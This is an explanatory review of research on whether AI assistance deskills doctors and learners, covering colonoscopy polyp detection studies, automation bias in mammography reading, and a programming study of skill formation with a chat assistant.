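The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel.

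The AI analyses the video as it is filmed and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall. The doctor still steers the camera and decides whether the box contains a polyp. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. Many of the extra adenomas are very small, and no trial has yet shown that finding them prevents cancer.

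### Four clinics in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the system switched itself on for some days and off for others, so whether a patient's colonoscopy was AI-assisted depended on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

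The main comparison covers only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the clinics introduced it and 648 in the three months after. It leaves out each clinic's first 100 procedures, when doctors were getting used to the tool. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

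The doctors used the AI in another 734 colonoscopies during the second period and found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. That rate was higher than on days without AI in the same period and lower than the 28.4 per cent they found before they had any AI, but either difference could be due to chance.

Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, earlier trials in which the same doctors treated both groups exaggerated its benefit. Patients in the comparison group would have received a worse colonoscopy than the same doctors would have given before they used AI. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking which doctors in each trial had already used AI.

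A large American trial avoids the problem by comparing whole hospitals. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at 42 veterans' facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at 97 that did not. Doctors at the comparison sites had no AI at work to rely on, so deskilling cannot explain the gain. The American result also makes the Polish one harder to explain. If AI normally raises detection, the Polish doctors should have beaten their old rate of 28.4 per cent on days with AI. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else was lowering detection that winter, both with and without AI.

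### What else changed that winter

No clinic in the Polish study went without AI, so the fall could be due to anything else that changed around December 2021. Budzyń and colleagues kept the periods short to limit this risk, and argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. But that argument also counts against their own explanation, that using AI eroded those skills. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questioned whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*.

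Osmani also pointed to the workload. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may be more tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics see more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have replaced screening colonoscopies with waiting-list ones without working longer hours. The study does not give their total workload, and patients from a waiting list may differ from those the clinics saw before.

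The recorded differences between patients do not explain the fall. The second group had more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, and younger patients have fewer. Correcting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, and Zhou adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to go without AI.

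With only 19 doctors, a few people can also strongly affect the overall result. The detection rate of the five women fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance. The women account for about two thirds of the shortfall in detections, although they did only about a quarter of the later procedures. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, in which unusually high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the best performers fell furthest, but not why the average fell, since unusually low scores should also have risen. Most of the doctors got worse, and only four improved.

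Other measures in the study changed less. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique calls the cancer figures reassuring and explains that cancers and large polyps are easier to see. Doctors found only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. If the doctors got worse, the decline was clearest in finding small growths.

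Budzyń and colleagues accept most of these limits. Replying to letters about the study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Three clinics in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger study from Norway. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at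 least 100 colonoscopies in each phase.

Pedersen and colleagues counted a colonoscopy as a success if the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it needs no laboratory analysis. The doctor estimates the polyp's size by eye, comparing it with an instrument of known size. The table shows these results beside the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it | Odds ratio, after versus before (95% interval) |
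|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The odds are the chance of finding something divided by the chance of finding nothing. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and 0.69 means the odds fell by 31 per cent.

The less experienced doctors found clearly more with the AI on. After it was switched off, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. Three of the six experienced doctors got better and three got worse. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the benefit of AI to last after its removal, but they detected neither upskilling nor deskilling.

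The less experienced group's overall rate was higher after AI than before, at 36.3 against 31.9 per cent, but the odds ratio is almost exactly 1. This is because three of the seven doctors, all with below-average rates to begin with, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. If every doctor in the group had kept their original rate, the group's rate in the last phase would still have been 35.8 per cent.

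The odds ratio adjusts for which doctor did each procedure, but not for differences between patients. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors saw older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes should have made polyps more common. These doctors had also gained about 17 months of practice, on average, since the first phase, so they might have been expected to improve. Either the change in patients or the extra practice could hide a small loss of skill. The experienced doctors' patients changed much less, and each of those doctors did at least 47 colonoscopies in the last phase, so their result is more reliable.

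### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For experienced doctors, the confidence intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. From a starting detection rate of 28.4 per cent, a fall of roughly two to five percentage points, smaller than the one in the headlines, would fit both sets of data. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the studies' results about 7 times in 100. The Norwegian interval does exclude a fall as big as the Polish study's best estimate, and the Polish interval excludes the possibility that there was no fall.

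The Norwegian and Polish studies also measured different things. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to overlook. In Poland, detection of the more dangerous growths did not decline either. Both results would make sense if doctors who had used AI missed more of the smallest growths but found the larger ones as well as before.

Timing could also matter. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the tool.

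Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian endoscopists never relied on the AI enough to lose skill. Their detection did not improve when it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors should not lose skill from a tool they mostly ignore, so the absence of deskilling in this group may not apply to doctors who depend on AI heavily.

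Much of the press coverage reports only the Polish study, which came out almost ten months before the Norwegian one. For example, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) appeared a month after the Norwegian results, under a summary line that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians". Some academic reviews also omit the Norwegian study. Sánchez (2026) searched the literature in July and August 2026 for *Augmentation or erosion?* but still based the discussion of lost colonoscopy skill on the Polish study alone, while classing such single studies as weak evidence. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, weighs both studies and calls the evidence inconsistent.

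### Three years in Japan, and new doctors trained with AI

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so the doctors worked both with and without it throughout, as in Poland. The researchers analysed 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without, matched so that the two groups were similar.

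Okumura and colleagues tracked the doctors' performance with a running total that goes up or down after each procedure, depending on whether the doctor found an adenoma. A change in the slope of the total shows a change in performance. Doctors who had detection rates of at least 25 per cent before AI arrived improved over time even in rooms without AI. Those with lower rates neither improved nor declined in those rooms.

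This is evidence against a steady loss of skill over three years of mixed use. It is weaker evidence that the AI improved anyone's skills because, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve over three years anyway, and the hospital had no comparison group who never used AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the findings, notes that the study included no beginners and that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

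Henry and East found that, in the Japanese data, doctors detected 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it, which might mean that the AI's boxes draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that these cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for the AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the matching had missed. That is plausible, but such a difference would weaken any comparison between the two sets of rooms. The trend within the rooms without AI depends less on the matching.

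*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three new doctors who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. All six then did 1,000 colonoscopies unaided. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, against 30.3 per cent for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5 against 7.1 per cent), which are flat growths that are harder to see.

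This result is the opposite of never-skilling, but it rests on three doctors in each group. With 3,000 patients per group, the difference in detection is far too large to be chance, yet it may only mean that one group had more careful doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an October 2026 review of five randomised trials, still lists the effect of AI training on later unaided work as the priority for research.

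### Lost ability or less effort

A doctor who finds fewer adenomas on a day without AI may have lost some of the ability to spot them, or may be as able as before but look less carefully after getting used to the AI's help. The remedy depends on which of these is the cause, as with the pilots whose minds wandered.

Budzyń and colleagues lean towards reduced effort as the explanation. They suppose that relying on AI leaves doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide alone. The speed of the decline also suggests this, since attention can slip within weeks, while skills built over decades should fade more slowly. The recovery that Pedersen and colleagues propose would fit too, because a doctor who knows the AI has gone for good has every reason to look carefully again. But none of this is direct evidence, and the Norwegian result would look the same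 if there had been no decline to recover from.

Van de Sande and colleagues call a third possibility skill reallocation. Doctors whose AI reliably points out polyps may focus less on scanning the image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias, in which a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion from the AI. Reallocation is sensible while the AI is on and causes trouble only if the doctor keeps the same habits when it is off.

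An experiment by Troya and colleagues, which several of these papers cite, found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the AI was on. This could mean that the doctors were making less effort or that they were directing it elsewhere. But the experiment measured doctors while they had the AI, so it doesn't show what they do once it is switched off.

The Polish study did not record how long doctors spent on the inspection. If they had started to hurry on days without AI, effort would be the likely cause. The new doctors who trained with AI spent about nine minutes on the inspection, compared with eight for the others. Orzeszko and colleagues attribute the difference to a habit of careful looking that the frequent alerts had encouraged. The AI may have increased effort in this case, although times were missing for 38 per cent of the procedures. The Norwegian registry recorded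 usable times only for patients from whom the doctor removed nothing.

Eye tracking would also help show why a doctor missed an adenoma that was plainly on the screen. Either the doctor's eyes never settled on it, which is a fault in the search, or they did and the doctor failed to recognise it, which looks more like lost ability. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* reports that doctors tend to miss small adenomas when their gaze jumps across the picture, and estimates that the eye must rest on a growth for at least a tenth of a second to register it. Clinics could look for missed adenomas by running the AI afterwards on recordings of colonoscopies done without it. Software can already grade a whole examination from its video, as Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes.

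Even eye tracking leaves some doubt, because searching well is partly a skill. Researchers could resolve more of it by testing doctors on recorded clips with known adenomas before a clinic introduces AI, and on a comparable set some months later. They would tell the doctors each time that their answers will be marked, because people who know they are being tested usually try hard. If doctors whose detection had dropped in ordinary work scored as well as ever on the clips, that would mean they could still recognise an adenoma but had stopped looking closely enough.

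## Radiology: how people check a machine that is usually right

The colonoscopy studies tested doctors without the AI they had got used to. In radiology, the better evidence is about whether doctors notice when the AI they are using is wrong. Most of it comes from breast screening, where radiologists look for cancer in mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and recall the few women who need further tests. In Britain and Sweden, two people read each mammogram, and colleagues settle disagreements in a step called arbitration.

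AI can enter this process at several points. As a first reader, it marks suspicious areas before a radiologist reviews the case. As a second reader, it replaces one of the two people and assesses the case itself. It can also sort cases by risk, so that radiologists spend more time on the riskier ones. Finally, it can display marks and scores while a radiologist is reading. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) notes that this last use involves the most interaction with the radiologist, so hospitals need to know beforehand how it affects different readers.

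### Two kinds of error

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader does not recall. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and a reader recalls 8 of them along with 20 of the 990 healthy women. The sensitivity is 80 per cent and the specificity is 970/990, or about 98 per cent. Even with that specificity, 20 of the 28 recalled women are healthy.

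Readers can raise sensitivity while lowering specificity, or the reverse, without getting any better or worse at reading. If this reader recalled every doubtful case, they might catch a ninth cancer but recall 99 healthy women, making sensitivity and specificity both 90 per cent. When the two measures move in opposite directions, the reader may only have become more or less willing to recall women.

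### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues made the first clear measurement of automation bias in AI-assisted mammography in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram they showed a suggestion that they had chosen themselves but presented as an AI's. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

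| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored almost the same when the AI's suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. So a hospital that looked only at results with a reliable AI could hardly tell its novices from its experts.

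Every reading came with a suggestion, so the figures do not show how many mammograms the radiologists would have classified correctly without one. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice sways even experts, but it is not a reliable way to estimate how often this happens in a clinic.

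Later studies mostly agree that experience protects people, but not on how much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times, so the false marks seem to have had no effect on them. With only 30 readings per group, though, the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts.

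In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists showed automation bias in 36 per cent of the cases in which the researchers had made the AI's advice wrong. Again the least experienced were the most susceptible. Maps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved the figure. But Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that such maps show where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

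Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to prevent the problem. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through written cases with suggestions from a language model. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial included no physicians who hadn't taken the course, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

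It is also unclear how much of this bias is specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert.

### Cancers the AI does not mark

An AI can also mislead readers by marking nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with a commercial system and ten readers from Britain's national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

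On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the AI. They apparently took the absence of a mark to mean that nothing was there. The readers were experienced and used a real product, which answers two of the objections to the earlier experiment. However, they always read without AI first, so something else that changed between the two rounds could have contributed to the drop.

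Unexpectedly, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy women whom the AI had falsely marked, but only 21 per cent when they read the same mammograms alone. The AI marked any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers would have recalled her without the AI, and two with it.

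So with the AI, the readers recalled fewer women, both when it had missed a cancer and when it had marked a healthy breast. Part of the fall in sensitivity may reflect a general reluctance to recall. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found the same pattern in 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81 to 75 per cent and specificity rose from 67 to 86 per cent. After seeing the AI's output, individual readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to clear and only 6 from clear to suspicious. About two thirds of the changes to clear were correct, but in the other third the woman had cancer.

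Eye tracking gives some evidence of how readers miss cancers that the AI has not marked. Taib and colleagues found that on these cases readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Pesapane attributes the misses to a contraction in the readers' search. But a drop of about 6 per cent in this rate looks too small to explain sensitivity falling by almost half. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and decided against recall because the AI had not marked it.

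In an earlier eye-tracking study, radiologists reading mammograms with AI spent more time on the areas it marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Their accuracy improved, according to RSNA (2025), the radiology society whose journal published the study. Focusing on the marks makes sense as long as they are good, but it leaves less attention for anything the AI missed.

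### Overruling the AI when it is right

People who check an AI can also trust it too little. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres and replaced the second human reader with Google's AI. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in normal work. The researchers had three years of follow-up on the women, so they could count cancers that nobody had detected at the time.

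Before arbitration, when the AI was one of the two readers, at least one reader had flagged 34 per cent of the cancers that would be found at the next screening round, compared with 13 per cent when both readers were human. After arbitration the figures were 8 and 6 per cent, so the arbiters had discarded most of the AI's advantage. In total, they overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or soon would.

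Many of these decisions were reasonable given what the arbiters could see. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the women, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. It had marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24. Arbitration also raised specificity from 88 to 97 per cent, which spared roughly 3,900 healthy women a recall. Detection was about the same as with two human readers, so the human check removed false alarms but also dismissed some early cancers. If a machine can detect signs that people cannot, people who reject whatever looks unconvincing will reject some of its best findings.

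Radiologists may also be more critical of an AI than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave second readers a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI, mostly because the second readers rejected its false alarms. Telling them the source of the first opinion raised the share of errors they corrected from 14 to 19 per cent.

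This is evidence against blind trust, but it concerns false alarms, which are easier to catch than missed cancers. Across all the first opinions in the study, second readers cancelled 193 of 394 false alarms and found 20 of 52 missed cancers. A false alarm gives the checker a particular spot to inspect, whereas finding a missed cancer requires searching the whole image, as the first reader was supposed to have done.

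### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled as the proportion of bags with a target fell from half to 1 in 100. This happens partly because people who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before reporting one.

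Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists during their routine work. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the screening caseload of a hospital with 14 breast radiologists. Cancer was still rare, at about 1 per cent of cases, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed during routine work.

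The two settings differed in the number of cancers, and the radiologists also knew that the second was an experiment. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that motivation should have been higher with what seemed to be real patients, but people may also concentrate harder when they know someone will mark their answers. There was a similar gap between readings of the mammograms that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used. When radiologists first read them in ordinary screening, sensitivity was 61 per cent and specificity was 98 per cent. In the experiment, where half the women had cancer, other radiologists working without AI reached a sensitivity of 81 per cent and a specificity of 67 per cent.

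Someone who checks an accurate AI is looking for rare mistakes. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies published between 2019 and 2022, estimates that AI wrongly cleared a cancer in 0.02 to 0.12 per cent of screening mammograms, or one in every 800 to 5,000, depending on how readily it raised an alarm. As the AI improves, its errors become rarer, which probably makes people worse at catching those that remain. Pilots have the same difficulty monitoring an autopilot that rarely fails.

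In one experiment on automation bias, the advice was wrong in 30 per cent of the test cases, and in another it was wrong in nearly half. Real systems make fewer mistakes, so critics often object, reasonably, that such figures exaggerate the harm. But if rarity makes mistakes harder to notice, radiologists in a clinic might catch an even smaller share of them than the volunteers did. Nobody has yet measured that share by slipping known AI errors into ordinary AI-assisted work, as Evans and colleagues did with known cancers.

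### Computer-aided detection in the 2000s

Computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on an image, became common in American breast screening in the 2000s, after regulators approved it and insurers began to pay for it. The standard procedure was for radiologists to read the mammogram without the marks, then turn them on and look again.

CAD did not deliver the expected benefit. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared screening with and without CAD across many American centres and found no improvement in sensitivity, specificity or the number of cancers detected, as Patterson and Kunar report in *The message matters* (2024). Among radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it, sensitivity was lower with it. This comparison rules out the possibility that weaker radiologists worked where CAD was in use. Pesapane blames both how radiologists read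 alongside the software and how hospitals tested and introduced it.

Laboratory work supports part of that diagnosis. People find more cancers when CAD marks them correctly, but when CAD fails to mark a cancer, they are more likely to miss it than if they had searched without CAD. To test whether marks drawn on the image caused this by grabbing attention, Patterson and Kunar replaced them with a written message beside the image. In their study, 152 volunteers without medical training searched for cancers that appeared in a tenth of the images. The messages were right two thirds of the time.

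The volunteers still relied on the computer too much. They missed fewer cancers when it flagged only suspicious images and used definite wording ("Cancer Present") than when it used vaguer wording or gave a verdict on every image. People may stop searching when they are told explicitly that an image is clear. Students on a half-hour task have much less at stake than radiologists, but testing four versions of a message on professionals would be difficult.

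### The Swedish trial

Modern AI has done much better than CAD. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on its risk and marked suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

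Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI was missing many additional dangerous cancers. The AI also cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, according to Sánchez. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

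This is far stronger evidence than any of the experiments on automation bias. The two are compatible because radiologists using AI can become much worse at catching its misses but still find more cancers overall, which benefits patients. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers. Radiologists working alone find 73 of those 90 and 7 of the other 10, for a total of 80. With the AI, they find 85 of the marked cancers but only 4 of the unmarked ones, for a total of 89.

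The trial therefore measures how well the radiologists read with the AI. It does not show how well they would read without it, whether that ability changed while they used it, or how many of the AI's errors they caught.

Sorting may also affect how alert radiologists are. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that radiologists unconsciously become more willing to recall patients when cancer is common among the cases in front of them. That would help with the high-risk group, where sorting gathers the likely cancers. By the same reasoning, radiologists would be less alert when they read the low-risk group, where cancer is rarer than in ordinary screening and any cancer is one the AI has underrated.

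### What trainees learn

Trainees have the most to gain from an AI that is always available to teach them, and possibly the most to lose. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues studied eight radiology residents, doctors in specialist training, at a hospital in Brescia. The residents scored lung damage from 0 to 18 on 150 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They scored 50 without AI, 50 with the AI's scores available at the click of a button, and 50 with its scores always displayed. The AI was more accurate at this task than the average radiologist.

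When they had the choice, the residents consulted the AI in 70 per cent of cases. Their scores were more accurate with the AI and agreed better with one another. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 when the AI's scores were displayed.

The researchers also checked what happened when the AI was wrong by more than 2 points, the largest error that experts considered acceptable. At first the residents' errors grew about as fast as the AI's. Once the AI was wrong by more than 3 points, the residents' errors levelled off at just under 3 points on average. Savardi and colleagues describe the residents as resilient to the AI's errors. A less generous reading is that they rejected absurd scores but went along with moderately wrong ones, which are harder to spot. The X-rays that misled the AI may also simply have been difficult for everybody.

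The residents improved while they used the AI, but the study did not test them afterwards without it, so it did not measure the lasting upskilling its title suggests. Other studies of trainees have the same limitation. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 radiologists in Singapore. With AI, the sensitivity of senior residents rose from 55 to 64 per cent and that of junior residents from 57 to 62 per cent, while fully qualified consultants gained only 2 percentage points.

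In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents saw the AI's output alongside their own earlier assessments. They changed their classification in only about 10 per cent of readings, and overall their classifications moved slightly closer to the experts'. Committing to an answer first may have made them less easily swayed. But they would also have looked at each image a second time, and the study had no group that did so without AI.

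The next step would be to retest radiologists without AI after months or years of using it, but Sánchez found no study that had done so. Radiology therefore has good evidence on how people work with AI over a few weeks, but almost none on how it affects their own ability over a career.

The long-term effect may depend on where the AI enters the process. If it acts as an independent second reader, the remaining radiologist still reads every mammogram alone and keeps practising. Screening programmes that work this way could compare radiologists' verdicts with later diagnoses each year to find out whether unaided skill is changing. If the AI displays its marks during every reading, radiologists get no practice reading alone, and the hospital has no record of how well they read without it.

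## Beginners who learn with AI from the start

Most of the pilots, endoscopists and radiologists described so far had learned their work by doing it themselves. People entering these jobs now may have AI from their first day. If the AI does the work that would have taught them, they never acquire the skill.

Experts who have been deskilled can recover skills they once had. A rusty pilot can practise in a simulator, and an endoscopist who has grown careless can start looking closely again. Someone affected by never-skilling has to learn the skill from scratch, and may not know they lack it. Never-skilling is also harder to measure. Researchers could compare the Polish endoscopists' results with their own earlier ones. Beginners have no earlier results, so a study of them needs a comparison group who learned without AI, and such people are becoming rare.

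An employer may take decades to notice the loss. Suppose a department has 30 reviewers who can recognise a bad answer unaided. One of them retires each year, and every replacement can review work only with AI's help. After five years, 25 of the original reviewers remain, and the newcomers can take doubtful cases to them. After 25 years, only five remain to help or teach the newcomers, even though no reviewer's own skill has declined.

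Much of the discussion concerns medicine. According to Cottingham (2026), Ke and colleagues, who described never-skilling in medical education, expect it to happen in three ways: students stop working out diagnoses because the AI supplies them, never learn when to check its output, and lose the habit of monitoring their own reasoning. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) mention a second-year resident who had a flawless AI-written note but struggled to explain its reasoning. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, cautions that direct causal evidence from clinical trainees is still lacking. The small study of new doctors who trained on colonoscopy with AI suggested the opposite of never-skilling. Better evidence comes from programming and school mathematics, where researchers have randomly assigned AI to learners and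 then tested them without it.

### Routine work as training

In many professions, beginners learn on tasks that their seniors find dull. New programmers fix bugs and build small, well-defined features. The employer gets useful work, and the junior learns how the system fits together and how it breaks. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) points out that these are the tasks AI can most easily take over. Because these tasks were never formal training, a company can stop giving them to juniors without anyone deciding to cut training.

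Trainees can lose practice even if they keep their jobs. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, where the expert surgeon controls the procedure from a console and needed less help from trainees. The approved way of learning, by taking part in the surgery, stopped working, and some trainees found other ways to learn.

Fewer young programmers may now be getting a start. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites payroll data from Stanford's 2026 AI Index showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since late 2022, while employment of older developers in the same firms grew by 6 to 12 per cent. These figures do not establish that AI caused the fall, because a firm that recruits fewer graduates for any reason will see its youngest group shrink first as existing staff move into the next age band.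 Whatever the cause, fewer people are beginning the work that produces senior developers.

Those who do get hired may learn less from the job. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studied the accountants who forgot their routine tasks, told Lenharo that the next generations of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well without hands-on experience. Individual firms have little reason to prevent this, because each saves money now and can hope to hire experienced people later, though only if someone else has trained them.

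### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what programmers learn when AI helps them with something unfamiliar. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that run several jobs at once. The first task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to write code that retrieved records and handled missing ones. All had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution.

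Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, though that difference could be due to chance. All 26 people in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. A manager who saw only the finished code would therefore have preferred the AI group, even though it had learned less.

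These people were new to Trio but not to programming. More than half had at least seven years' experience, and those without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The study is therefore about learning a new tool on the job, which programmers do throughout their careers. Complete beginners might lose more, because they have less general knowledge to rely on.

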